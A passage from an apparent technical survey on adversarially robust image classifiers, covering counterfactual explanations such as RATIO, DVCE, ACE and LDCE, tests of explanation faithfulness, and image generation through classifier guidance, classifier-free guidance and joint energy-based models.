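Both versions also describe how to carry out a targeted adversarial attack. Neither requires the change to mean anything to a person, and the preference for small changes makes the problem worse.

The three-number pictures from the previous section show why. The classifier there had log-odds of 2x₁ + 100x₃, where x₁ described the object and x₃ was 0 in every natural picture. For a picture with x₁ = 1, lowering x₃ by 0.02 reaches the decision boundary. Changing the object instead would mean lowering x₁ by 1, which is 50 times as large a change, so the optimiser never makes that change. For the perfect classifier, with log-odds of 2x₁, changing the object is the smallest change that reaches the boundary.

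Augustin, Meinke and Hein saw the same thing in a real standard network, which became very confident almost at once while the picture gained only fine-grained noise. The noise is an accurate explanation in a narrow sense, since an almost invisible change is enough to change the classifier's answer, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether the classifier has learned sensible features.

### Explaining a robust classifier

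Augustin, Meinke and Hein developed RATIO, a training method meant to yield classifiers that produce explanations of their own decisions. RATIO adds a second set of pictures, from outside the dataset, to ordinary adversarial training, and trains the network to give every class the same probability on them, even under attack. The table compares RATIO with plain adversarial training at the same ℓ2 training budget. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

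| Dataset and ℓ2 test budget | Standard | Adversarial training | RATIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 96.2% / 0.0% | 94.0% / 65.0% | 93.5% / 70.5% |
| SVHN, 0.5 | 97.3% / 0.9% | 96.7% / 63.0% | 96.8% / 64.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.5 | 81.5% / 0.0% | 75.8% / 37.3% | 74.4% / 42.4% |
| Restricted ImageNet, 3.5 | 96.6% / 0.0% | 95.5% / 36.7% | 95.5% / 43.0% |

A developer who wants a self-explaining classifier gives up less than 3 points of clean accuracy on three of the four datasets and 7 points on CIFAR-100.

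Counterfactuals for the robust CIFAR-10 networks gained pointed ears for "cat", wheels for "car" and antlers for "deer". The results were slightly worse on CIFAR-100, and on Restricted ImageNet the new features were often misaligned. RATIO and plain adversarial training produced similar features on CIFAR-10 pictures, but on pictures from outside the dataset, plain adversarially trained networks became confident before any clear class features appeared. RATIO's confidence tended to rise only once the features were visible, so its counterfactuals are a better guide to its confidence. Augustin, Meinke and Hein judged all of these pictures by eye, without a user study.

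Boreiko and colleagues moved to the full ImageNet dataset, where the choice of distance matters more. Changes made under an ℓ2 budget spread into the background, while an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of all the changes, produced extreme colours in a few pixels. They chose the ℓ1.5 norm as a compromise and asked 18 machine-learning researchers to rate counterfactuals made from 94 pictures. The table shows how often the raters found that a counterfactual looked realistic, showed meaningful features of the target class, or changed the picture in a subtle but understandable way.

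| Budget | Realistic | Meaningful | Subtle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 23.5% | 37.5% | 34.7% |
| ℓ1.5 | 38.2% | 63.1% | 49.1% |
| ℓ2 | 33.8% | 64.0% | 41.5% |

Even with a robust classifier, raters found most of the pictures unrealistic. The study also did not measure whether the pictures helped anyone predict what the classifier would do, which would test an explanation more directly.

The quality of explanations also depends on how robust the classifier is. Boreiko and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with five ℓ2 budgets. A budget of 0.1 was too small for good counterfactuals, budgets from 0.25 to 0.75 gave similar results, and a budget of 1 produced more artefacts. Srinivas and colleagues similarly found that gradients are most meaningful at an intermediate level of robustness.

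### Using a robust network to find flaws in standard ones

A robust substitute can still suggest what to look for in a standard classifier. When Boreiko and colleagues made counterfactuals for "Granny Smith", a type of apple, the robust network kept adding something that looked like text. Almost none of the 1,300 training pictures of these apples contained ordinary text, but 90 had a watermark, 53 of them from the same stock-photo company.

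Boreiko and colleagues added that company's watermark to the test pictures to see whether standard networks had the same flaw. Precision here is the share of pictures a network labels "Granny Smith" that actually show one.

| Network | Accuracy, before and after | Precision for "Granny Smith", before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.5% / 50.4% | 61.1% / 43.8% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 76.0% / 62.3% | 90.3% / 53.2% |
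| Standard EfficientNet-B7 | 86.6% / 84.1% | 90.3% / 68.3% |

The watermark made all three networks misclassify other things as apples. The conclusion about the standard networks is sound because it is based on their own outputs for altered pictures, and only the idea came from the robust network. Similarly, counterfactuals for "white shark" often showed bars instead of a shark, and many of the training pictures included the cages that protect divers.

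This approach finds only flaws that the two kinds of network share. If a standard network relies on a fine pattern that adversarial training removes, the robust network's counterfactuals will never show it.

### Projecting gradients onto a cone

Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, tried to explain standard ImageNet classifiers more directly. Their method, DVCE, uses a diffusion model to keep the picture realistic and a robust classifier to clean up the standard classifier's gradient:

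1. Add noise to the original picture, up to the midpoint of the diffusion process.
2. Estimate what the noisy picture would look like without noise, and give this estimate to both classifiers, since neither needs to have learned from noisy pictures.
3. Compute each classifier's gradient for the target class.
4. If the two gradients are within 30° of each other, use the robust one. Otherwise, turn the robust gradient towards the standard one until the angle is 30°.
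5. Take one denoising step, shifted in the resulting direction and back towards the original picture.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until no noise is left.

The directions within 30° of the standard gradient form a cone, so step 4 is called cone projection. When the gradients are more than 30° apart, the new direction is

u = cos 30° · v + sin 30° · w ≈ 0.87v + 0.5w

where v is the standard gradient scaled to length 1, and w is the part of the robust gradient at right angles to v, also scaled to length 1. Since u is always close to v, a small enough step along it raises the standard classifier's probability for the target class.

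In a study with 20 raters, the raters judged DVCE's changes meaningful in 62.0% of ratings, compared with 48.4% for the earlier ℓ1.5 method, and judged its pictures realistic in 34.7%, compared with 24.6%. Augustin and colleagues made all the rated pictures for the robust ResNet-50, without cone projection, because the earlier method works only on robust classifiers. The study therefore supports the use of a diffusion model, but it did not test how well cone projection explains a standard classifier.

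### How much comes from the robust helper?

Farid and colleagues argue that the robust classifier determines most of what a person sees, even though the standard gradient accounts for three-quarters of the squared length of u in the formula. They measured the angle between the two gradients while DVCE processed 100 pictures and found that it exceeded 60° in about 98% of cases. Two random directions in a space with 196,608 dimensions, one for each pixel value, are almost certain to be nearly at right angles, so the two gradients mostly pointed in different directions. In the examples they show, removing the standard classifier made little difference to the picture.

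A likely reason is that the standard gradient mostly adds noise, which people barely notice and the diffusion model tends to remove, while the robust gradient adds visible features. Augustin and colleagues' tests are consistent with this. With a cone of 15° or less, which keeps the direction closer to the standard gradient, the pictures often showed no features of the target class.

Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, measured the helper's contribution by running the method with and without cone projection. They changed 300 ImageNet pictures to similar classes, such as cheetah to leopard, and counted how many the classifier being explained assigned to the target class. They repeated the count with several other classifiers as a rough substitute for human judges. They also included a network with random weights, which has no learned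 behavior to explain.

| Classifier to explain | Reached target, with helper | According to other classifiers | Reached target, without helper | According to other classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 95% | 28–54% | 83% | 1–20% |
| Swin-L | 90% | 30–64% | 71% | 1–28% |
| AlexNet | 99% | 32–43% | 98% | 3–10% |
| Random network | 0% | 14–23% | 0% | 0–4% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 84% | 66–76% | – | – |

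Without the helper, most of the pictures for standard classifiers were adversarial examples, which changed that classifier's prediction but rarely those of other classifiers. With the helper, other classifiers assigned far more of the pictures to the target class. But the helper also moved 14% to 23% of the random network's pictures to the target class, about half the share for ConvNeXt-L when both are measured with the same four classifiers. Some of the visible changes in a DVCE picture would therefore probably appear regardless of which classifier is being explained.

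Väth and colleagues recommend discarding every picture that the classifier under study doesn't assign to the target class. This would remove all of the random network's pictures, but it wouldn't show which parts of the remaining pictures the classifier had responded to. The helper might add a leopard's spots to a picture while the standard gradient adds faint noise, and the noise alone might change the classifier's answer. Removing the noise and running the classifier again would test this.

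Some evidence suggests that the standard classifier does influence the result. The robust ResNet-50 adds watermark text to pictures of Granny Smith apples, but the text did not appear when Augustin and colleagues used it as the helper for a Swin transformer and a ConvNeXt. They suggest that these two networks may lack the flaw because they were first trained on a larger dataset. Nobody has confirmed this by adding the watermark to the networks' test pictures, so the networks may still have the flaw and the cone projection may have hidden it.

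*Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models*, a 2023 paper on eye scans, used gradients from a plain disease classifier to turn healthy scans into diseased ones, but the resulting lesions were hardly noticeable. Adding a robust classifier through cone projection made them much more realistic. The plain classifier was enough to remove lesions from diseased scans, perhaps because the diffusion model already tends to produce healthy tissue. A doctor who saw only the final image could not tell whether a lesion reflected the features the plain classifier uses to detect disease or those the robust one uses.

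DVCE also needs a robust classifier trained on similar data, and few are available to download outside CIFAR and ImageNet. Augustin and colleagues call this dependence a limitation and suggest looking for another way to remove noise from the gradient.

### Filtering the change through a diffusion model

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, do without a robust classifier. Their method, ACE, attacks the standard classifier through a filter that removes adversarial noise:

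1. Add a little noise to the current picture and remove it again with a few steps of a diffusion model.
2. Give the filtered picture to the classifier and compute the loss for the target class.
3. Backpropagate through both the classifier and the diffusion model to get the gradient for the unfiltered picture.
4. Take a PGD step, with a penalty for moving away from the original, and repeat 50 times.
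5. Mark the regions that changed most. Run the diffusion model again to clean up those regions, and restore the original picture everywhere else.

A change that the filter removes can't affect the loss, so the search tends to find changes that the filter keeps, such as a different mouth shape. The method uses diffusion purification, described earlier as a defence, to explain decisions. On photographs of faces, more than 99% of the final images changed the classifier's prediction of smiling or age. On three pairs of similar ImageNet classes, the share was 81% to 97% with an ℓ2 penalty and 47% to 85% with an ℓ1 penalty.

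The diffusion model has no information about the target class, so only the classifier can push the picture towards that class. This is a clear advantage over cone projection. But the diffusion model has learned which features occur together. If smiling people in its training pictures usually have raised cheeks, it may raise the cheeks whenever the classifier's gradient changes the mouth. Jeanneret and colleagues found signs that their diffusion model reproduces such links between facial attributes.

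Two of ACE's suggestions were checked with real photographs. The counterfactuals implied that frowning makes the classifier more likely to label a person "old", and when one person frowned in a photograph, the label changed from "young" to "old". The classifier also labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up on the cheeks raised its confidence. These tests involved very few people, but like the watermark test, they relied on the classifier's answers and not on the realism of a generated picture.

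Farid and colleagues' method, LDCE, uses a different filter. Like Ganz and colleagues, they estimate a perfect classifier's gradient from a diffusion model's scores with and without the class. LDCE compares this estimate with the standard classifier's gradient at each position in a compressed version of the picture. It sets the standard classifier's gradient to zero wherever the angle between the two is more than about 50°.

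The remaining gradient comes from the classifier, but the diffusion model determines which parts are kept. On ImageNet, 98.4% of pictures reached the target class without the filter and 83.1% with it, while the filtered pictures were more realistic. The filter evidently blocks some changes that would have altered the classifier's answer. If the classifier relies on something the diffusion model doesn't associate with the class, such as a watermark, LDCE may remove the evidence a developer needs.

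LDCE has still led to useful findings. Counterfactuals for a standard ResNet-50 suggested that it fails to recognise young bald eagles because they haven't yet grown white heads. Farid and colleagues collected 50 photographs of young eagles from the internet, and the network misclassified 88% of them. Retraining its last layer on half of the photographs reduced its errors on the other half.

Using only real pictures also limits the helper's influence. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) take a second photograph that the classifier assigns to the target class and find regions that push the answer towards that class when pasted into the first. People learning to tell bird species apart did better when they saw these explanations as well as the training pictures. This shows that the explanations taught people about birds, but not necessarily how the classifier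 works.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the classifier reaches its answers, which a realistic picture may not do. A faithful explanation can still be useless, as some adversarial examples are.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) sets three conditions for a faithful counterfactual. The picture must be realistic, nearby realistic pictures must also receive the target class, and the change must point nearly along the normal, the direction perpendicular to the classifier's decision boundary. For a standard classifier, the first and third conditions can conflict. In the three-number example, a realistic change can't alter x₃, but the normal points almost entirely along x₃. The cosine between them is at most 2/√10,004, or about 0.02, but the third condition requires a value near 1. A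 perfect classifier would meet both conditions, because its gradient lies along the surface of natural pictures.

Since nobody can check the conditions directly on real pictures, the paper uses a substitute, the non-adversarial rate:

non-adversarial rate = flips that also change a retrained network's answer / all flips

If 80 of 100 counterfactuals change the classifier's answer and 60 of those 80 also change the answer of a second, separately trained network, the rate is 75%. This is a reasonable test for noise that exploits one network's exact weights. But adversarial examples often fool several networks, so a high rate doesn't prove that a change is meaningful. A low rate may also understate how good the explanation is, because a counterfactual that correctly reveals a flaw in the classifier counts as adversarial if the second network doesn't share that flaw.

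*FiRe* (2026), another method, aims to change the prediction while preserving content that is irrelevant to the decision. Which content is irrelevant depends on the classifier. To a person, the background of a shark picture is irrelevant, but a classifier that has learned to use cages as a cue may depend on it. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) extends counterfactuals to networks that predict a number instead of a class, and also draws on ACE's diffusion filter.

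The most convincing tests change one thing in the input and observe the answer, as with the watermarks and the frown. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) automates this for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in text. The method edits an object or attribute that the model gave as a reason, checks that the edit is valid and changed nothing else, and asks the question again. If the model said a road was wet because of the puddles, removing them should change its answer or its explanation.

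Such a test needs no input gradient, so it works as well on standard models as on robust ones. It also relies on a helper, the image editor, but this one causes fewer problems because it only makes a specified change, and the conclusion comes from the tested model's response. Someone still has to decide what to edit, though, because an ordinary classifier doesn't output reasons for its decisions. A gradient that people could read would help most with that choice.

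### Saliency maps, feature visualisation and feature inversion

The same difficulty affects other explanations that use gradients. A saliency map colours each pixel by the size of its input gradient, to show where a small change would affect the answer most. To make a standard classifier's map less speckled, developers often average the gradient over many noisy copies of the picture. But the average of the gradients is exactly the gradient of the average output:

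E[ ∇f(x + u) ] = ∇ E[ f(x + u) ]

where u is the noise. The cleaner map therefore describes a smoothed classifier like those in randomized smoothing, and not the classifier that made the decision. Saliency maps also need a picture in which the problem is present. Boreiko and colleagues point out that their counterfactuals revealed the cage flaw without using any pictures of white sharks.

Feature visualisation starts from noise or an ordinary picture and uses the gradient to change the image so that it activates one unit of the network as strongly as possible. With a standard network this tends to produce fine, meaningless patterns, so developers add penalties or image generators that favour natural-looking results. As with the helpers above, it is then unclear how much of the result reflects the network, because a convincing dog's face may come more from the generator than from the unit.

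Feature inversion tries to rebuild a picture from the network's internal features. If R(x) is the list of activations in a late layer, the method searches for

min over x′ of ‖R(x′) − R(x)‖₂

starting from noise or an unrelated picture. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues compared the two kinds of network in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019). With a robust network, the result looked much like the original picture. With a standard network, the features came close to matching, but the picture still looked like the starting point.

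The failed reconstruction accurately shows that two pictures with nothing visible in common can have almost the same features in the standard network. A successful reconstruction from a robust network shows what that network keeps of a picture, but not what a standard network keeps, even if both have the same architecture and training pictures.

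## How does the gap limit image generation with a classifier?

The shortage of robust classifiers has little effect on mainstream image generation, because the best-known generators no longer use a separate classifier. It still limits people who want to make or edit pictures by following a classifier's input gradient. Unlike an explanation, which has to describe the classifier that made the decision, a generated picture can come from any classifier that works. The limit therefore depends on which robust classifiers exist and which classes, image sizes and subjects they cover.

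Most public robust classifiers recognise either the CIFAR classes in 32 by 32 pixel images or the 1,000 ImageNet classes at about 224 by 224. Someone who wants to generate microscope images, or images of a species that ImageNet lacks, would usually have to train a robust classifier first. Robust CLIP encoders are a partial exception because they accept any phrase as a class, but they lose a lot of accuracy on some unusual subjects, such as satellite images.

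### Generation with one robust classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used one robust ResNet-50 per dataset to generate, repair, enlarge and edit pictures. To generate an ImageNet picture of a chosen class, they shrank the training pictures of that class by a factor of four, fitted a normal distribution to them, drew a random sample and enlarged it. The enlarged sample, or seed, is a blur of colours typical of the class. They then took 60 PGD steps of length 1 to lower the loss for that class, staying within an ℓ2 distance of 40 from the seed, about 13 times the budget of 3 used in training. The steps are deterministic, so all the variety within a class comes from the seeds.

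Santurkar and colleagues used two scores, the Inception Score and FID, to compare the results with those of BigGAN, then a leading generator. BigGAN is a generative adversarial network, which is trained to produce pictures that a second network can't tell from real ones. Both scores are based on Inception, a standard ImageNet classifier. The Inception Score is high when Inception gives one class a high probability for each picture and the pictures cover many classes. A lower FID, the measure introduced earlier with the scaling law, is better.

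| ImageNet pictures | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Real training pictures | 331.9 | – |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 259.0 | 36.0 |
| BigGAN | 233.1 | 7.4 |

The robust classifier wins on the Inception Score but loses badly on FID. Santurkar and colleagues attribute this to their pictures being essentially adversarial examples. The pictures raise one classifier's confidence, and adversarial examples often work on other classifiers too, including Inception. A good FID is harder to get this way because the pictures must also resemble real ones in their overall statistics. The Inception Score is therefore a poor measure for any method that works by raising a classifier's confidence.

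The ResNet-50 was only 45% accurate on ImageNet, so a classifier can add convincing features without being very accurate. *MAGIC* (2022) instead generated pictures with a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained against small perturbations to keep its accuracy high.

The other tasks used the same gradient steps with different constraints. To repair a picture with a missing patch, Santurkar and colleagues minimised

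L(x′, y) + λ · ‖(x − x′) ⊙ (1 − m)‖₂

where x is the damaged picture, m is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The second term penalizes changes outside the patch, so the class features appear mainly inside it. Some repairs differed from the original but still looked plausible, while others were clearly wrong. The same approach turned rough sketches of animals into realistic pictures. For enlarging pictures eightfold, the numerical gain over ordinary interpolation was small, at 21.53 decibels against 21.30, or about 5% less squared error, although the results looked sharper.

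Robustness doesn't guarantee that a classifier has learned the features a user wants to draw. Santurkar and colleagues trained a separate robust network for each pair of subjects, such as horses and zebras. When they changed horses into zebras, a network trained against ℓ2 perturbations added stripes, but one trained against ℓ∞ perturbations appeared to associate horses with blue sky, and its changes were not plausible.

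### Comparison with later generators

In *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used three public robust classifiers to generate ImageNet images at 256×256 pixels. They started from real photographs of things outside the ImageNet classes. The table compares the results with those of dedicated generators.

| Model | Clean accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|
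| Robust ResNet-50, ℓ2-trained | 64.91% | 15.12 |
| Robust WideResNet-50-4, ℓ2-trained | 71.25% | 37.33 |
| Robust ConvNeXt-L, ℓ∞-trained | 78.25% | 44.46 |
| ADM-G, a diffusion model from 2021 | – | 4.59 |
| DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model from 2023 | – | 2.27 |
| VAR-d30, an autoregressive model from 2024 | – | 1.73 |

The ResNet-50 does better than its 2019 counterpart, probably in part because it started from photographs instead of blurs. It is still far behind the dedicated generators, and newer generators are probably even further ahead.

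Among these three classifiers, the more accurate ones generate worse images. Yin and colleagues list zero gradient steps for the ConvNeXt-L, which presumably means that every step made the FID worse and that 44.46 is the score of the untouched photographs. Both this network and the one that failed on horses were trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Two cases don't prove that ℓ∞ training causes poor generation, and it can't explain the WideResNet's poor result. But RobustBench's main ImageNet track ranks models by ℓ∞ robustness, so its top models may be a bad choice for generation.

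### Classifier guidance

A diffusion model already produces realistic pictures, so a classifier only has to steer it towards a class. Classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol applied to these models in 2021, shifts each denoising step along the classifier's input gradient:

μ′ = μ + s · Σ · ∇ₓ log p(y | xₜ)

Here xₜ is the current noisy picture, μ is the average of the slightly cleaner pictures that the diffusion model proposes next, Σ is their variance, and s is the guidance scale. Suppose that, for one pixel value, μ is 0.50, Σ is 0.01 and the gradient is 3. The average moves to 0.53 with s = 1 and to 0.56 with s = 2.

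By the Bayes identity, adding a perfect classifier's gradient to the diffusion model's own direction gives the direction towards more typical pictures of the class. Multiplying the classifier's gradient by s has roughly the same effect as raising its probabilities to the power s. A picture with a probability of 90% has a 3-to-1 advantage over one with 30% when s = 1, and a 9-to-1 advantage when s = 2. A larger s therefore produces pictures that look more typical of the class but vary less.

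The classifier has to work on noisy pictures because xₜ is almost pure noise for much of the process. In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested a standard network that labelled small photographs of faces as female or not. Its accuracy fell to chance within the first quarter of the 400 noising steps. Generation runs from the noisiest step to the cleanest, so the network would be guessing for more than the first three-quarters of it. When they used its gradient anyway, the shifts were so large that the diffusion model could not recover, and it produced no usable pictures.

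Dhariwal and Nichol trained their classifier on noisy images, which solves this problem, but its gradient can still point partly along changes that raise the class probability without adding any visible feature of the class. Random noise penalizes sensitivity to these changes only weakly, because most of its effects cancel. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) cites a warning from Ho and Salimans that repeated steps along such gradients resemble an attack on Inception, the network used to compute FID. Guidance could therefore improve FID without improving the images.

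### Guidance with a robust classifier

Kawar and colleagues replaced the guiding classifier with a robust one. They had to train it themselves, because existing robust classifiers weren't trained on images with diffusion noise and don't take the noise level as an input. They added a random amount of noise to each ImageNet training image, then ran up to seven PGD steps with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, stopping as soon as the classifier misclassified the image. Without early stopping, the noise and the attack together could overwhelm the network at the start of training. They trained on about 31 million images, or 24 passes through ImageNet, with two GPUs.

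They then used each classifier to guide the same diffusion model, which already took the class as an input, and generated 50,000 pictures of 128 by 128 pixels. Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the share of real pictures that fall within the range of generated ones.

| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
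| Standard classifier, trained on noise | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust classifier, trained on noise | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

Guidance with the standard classifier provides about 96% of the total improvement in FID. People saw a larger difference between the two classifiers. Kawar and colleagues made 200 pairs of pictures, using the same class and random noise within each pair, and asked about 25 people per pair which picture was more realistic and closer to the description. Among people with a preference, the majority chose the robust classifier's picture in 61.5% of pairs and the standard classifier's in 31.5%. Across all individual answers, people favoured the robust classifier 40.4% of the time and the standard one 32.4% of the time, and otherwise saw no difference.

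Part of this preference may come from stronger guidance. Each classifier used the scale that had worked best for it, 1 for the robust one and 0.5 for the standard one. We would also expect a larger scale to raise precision and lower recall. A comparison at equal recall would separate the quality of the gradient from its strength. The study still gives good evidence that robust gradients help, but the gain is modest because the image depends mostly on the diffusion model.

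### Making a standard classifier's gradient usable

Vaeth and colleagues found a way to guide a diffusion model with a classifier that had never seen noise. (They use "robust" for classifiers trained on noisy pictures, not for adversarially trained ones.) As in DVCE, the classifier received the diffusion model's estimate of the finished picture at each step, and they backpropagated through both networks. This restored most of the classifier's accuracy, but its gradient still changed too abruptly from step to step. They therefore used a moving average:

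vₜ = 0.99 · vₜ₋₁ + 0.01 · gₜ

where gₜ is the new gradient and vₜ₋₁ is the average from the previous denoising step. The average starts at zero, so guidance is weak at first, when the picture is mostly noise and the gradient is least reliable. After 100 steps with a constant gradient, it would reach 63% of full strength.

On the small face pictures, this method achieved an FID of 13.9 against real pictures of the target class, better than the result with the classifier trained on noise. On synthetic pictures of three kinds of sports ball, the share the classifier labelled as baseballs rose from 30% to 91%, and the FID for baseballs fell from 155 to 19. Both tasks are easy and have few classes. Backpropagating through the diffusion model at every step takes much more memory.

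The evidence on ImageNet is mixed. In *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation*, Ma, Wang and Hu (2023) improved several leading diffusion models by up to 20% using ordinary downloaded classifiers, which they adjusted to improve calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy). In *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) give a theoretical argument that classifiers trained on clean pictures are more likely to produce adversarial gradients than those trained on noisy ones, and that they guide generation more slowly. Both results can hold because standard gradients are worse guides, but a diffusion model can filter out enough of their errors to make them useful.

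### Classifier-free guidance

The need for robust guidance fell mainly because developers stopped using classifiers. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) trains one diffusion network to predict the noise in a picture both with the class label and without it, by sometimes replacing the label with a blank. *A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025) writes the guided prediction in a form equivalent to

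ε̂ = ε(xₜ) + s · [ ε(xₜ, y) − ε(xₜ) ]

where ε(xₜ) is the prediction without the label and ε(xₜ, y) is the prediction with it. If the two predictions for one pixel value are 0.20 and 0.30, a scale of 3 gives 0.50. A scale of 1 gives the ordinary prediction for the class, and larger scales exaggerate what the label changes.

By the Bayes identity, the difference in brackets acts as a classifier's gradient, but it is computed from noise predictions, which a diffusion network is trained directly to get right. Ordinary classifier training scores only the class predictions, not the input gradient. This is probably why the method needs no adversarial training.

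GLIDE, DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, the text-to-image systems that made diffusion models popular, all adopted classifier-free guidance. The method works with captions as well as class labels, so users can ask for things that aren't on any fixed list of classes.

A separate classifier still has the advantage that a developer can add it to an existing generator to steer it towards something new. Classifier-free guidance works only for the kinds of label or text that the generator learned from. Kawar and colleagues point out that classifier guidance can also put several classes in one picture by adding their gradients. With class labels alone, a classifier-free model would need a separate label for every combination.

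### Optimising an image at several resolutions

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, generated pictures from standard CLIP models with neither a diffusion model nor adversarial training. Earlier work had moved in this direction. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) started from noise and raised the similarity between a picture and a phrase, while randomly shifting, recolouring and blurring the picture with noise so that the result had to survive such changes. Fort and Whitaker also changed how the picture itself is represented:

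I = ½ + ½ · tanh( Σᵣ resize₂₂₄(Pᵣ) )

Each Pᵣ is a picture of r by r pixels, where r ranges from 1 to 224. The method enlarges them all to full size, adds them up and uses tanh to keep the pixel values between 0 and 1. It then adjusts all the Pᵣ at once to bring CLIP's embedding of the combined picture closer to its embedding of the text.

This representation changes which pictures the gradient reaches first, but it still allows adversarial noise because the largest component can hold any pattern. One value in the 56 by 56 component controls a block of about 16 full-size pixels, and its gradient is roughly the sum of theirs. If all 16 gradients are 0.1, the sum is 1.6, but if they have the same size and random signs, it is typically about 0.4. Broad, consistent changes therefore grow faster than fine patterns. Fort and Whitaker acknowledge that they have no complete theory of why the method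 works so well.

Fort and Whitaker generated each picture in 100 steps, which took a few seconds on one GPU. At every step, they averaged the gradients from three CLIP models over 32 copies of the picture, each with added noise and a random shift of up to 56 pixels. The results include recognisable volcanoes, city scenes and national flags. Fort and Whitaker also filled in missing regions and reconstructed the main content of a photograph from its CLIP embedding, which has only 512 numbers.

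The evidence is a set of example pictures, without FID scores or human ratings, so we can't rank the method against robust classifiers or diffusion models. Quality varied between runs and prompts, and some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason. Fort and Whitaker also had to steer the pictures away from the phrase "Optical Character Recognition", because the requested content otherwise tended to appear as written words, which can match a phrase well without showing the thing it names.

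These results show that a network can produce recognisable pictures by gradient ascent without adversarial training, but they do not show that a standard network's raw gradient is enough. When Fort and Whitaker optimised the pixels directly, they got adversarial patterns. Adding random shifts, noise and several models gave some structure but no coherent picture. The multi-resolution representation was not enough without the shifts and noise.

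The averaging also makes standard and robust gradients harder to distinguish. The average gradient over many noisy copies is the gradient of a smoothed classifier, and Kaur and colleagues found that smoothed classifiers can have perceptually aligned gradients. Fort and Whitaker may therefore have made their models somewhat more robust during generation instead of during training. To measure how much adversarial training still adds, one could run the same procedure on standard and robust CLIP encoders, with and without the multi-resolution step, and ask people to rate the pictures.

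### One network as robust classifier and generator

A classifier's scores contain information that its probabilities discard. Scores of 5 and 1 for two classes give the same probabilities as scores of 2 and −2, about 98% and 2%. Joint energy-based models use the overall level of the scores to measure how realistic a picture is. They define its energy as

E(x) = −log Σ_y exp( f_y(x) )

where f_y(x) is the score for class y. The two pairs of scores give energies of about −5.02 and −2.02. Joint training lowers the energy of real pictures and raises that of unrealistic ones, so the gradient of the energy points away from realistic pictures and a generator can follow it in reverse.

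*Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines this idea with adversarial training on a WideResNet-28-10. The method searches near clean pictures for ones with high energy and trains the network to lower their energy to that of the clean pictures. On CIFAR-10, the network has 90.39% clean accuracy, 66.30% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and an FID of 27.42. A closely related version without the energy terms had an FID of 173.53, so those terms made generation possible.

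The energy terms explain less of the robustness. In that related version, removing them lowered accuracy under AutoAttack only from 64.61% to 62.96%. The best of the nine earlier methods in Jiang and colleagues' main comparison scored 55.52%, so most of the lead must come from something else in their setup. The result is also about 9 points higher than the much larger WideResNet-70-16's without extra training data, so it needs testing with attacks designed for this method. On ImageNet, Jiang and colleagues used only 100 classes and 64-by-64-pixel images.

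Yin and colleagues scaled the approach to the full ImageNet dataset. They start from a robust classifier and continue training as follows:

1. Take a photograph of something outside the ImageNet classes and change it with a series of gradient steps that lower its energy.
2. Train the network to assign low energy to real ImageNet pictures and high energy to the changed photographs.
3. At the same time, continue ordinary adversarial training on labelled pictures.

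Image generation starts from another outside photograph and follows the gradient of the chosen class's score for 14 to 36 steps. The table shows each network before and after joint training, with robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 3.

| Network | Gradient steps in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 15 | 64.91% → 61.31% | 39.96% → 39.96% | 15.12 → 6.87 |
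| ResNet-50 | 30 | 64.91% → 55.96% | 39.96% → 37.14% | 15.12 → 5.28 |
| WideResNet-50-4 | 30 | 71.25% → 64.45% | 45.86% → 45.84% | 37.33 → 6.23 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 110 | 78.25% → 75.78% | 33.38% → 56.40% | 44.46 → 3.29 |

The ConvNeXt-L now generates better pictures than ADM-G by this measure, though DiT-XL/2 and VAR-d30 remain ahead. Its large gain in robust accuracy probably reflects a change of norm, since its original developers trained it against ℓ∞ attacks. Improving the pictures lowers the networks' clean accuracy. The ResNet-50 loses 3.6 points with 15 steps and 9 points with 30, in addition to the accuracy it had already lost through adversarial training.

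The comparison with dedicated generators also favours the joint networks because each of their pictures begins as a real photograph, with natural lighting and texture that a diffusion model has to create from noise. Yin and colleagues report that networks trained from noise instead of photographs are just as accurate and robust and produce reasonable pictures, but that photographs give the best results. Inception Scores are again misleading, since one version of the WideResNet-50-4 scores 358.0, higher than the 331.9 that Santurkar and colleagues measured for real ImageNet pictures.

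In theory, Yin and colleagues' training teaches a network which pictures are realistic but not how common each kind is. In return, the same network can classify images, resist attacks and produce counterfactual images to explain its own decisions, all without a helper model.

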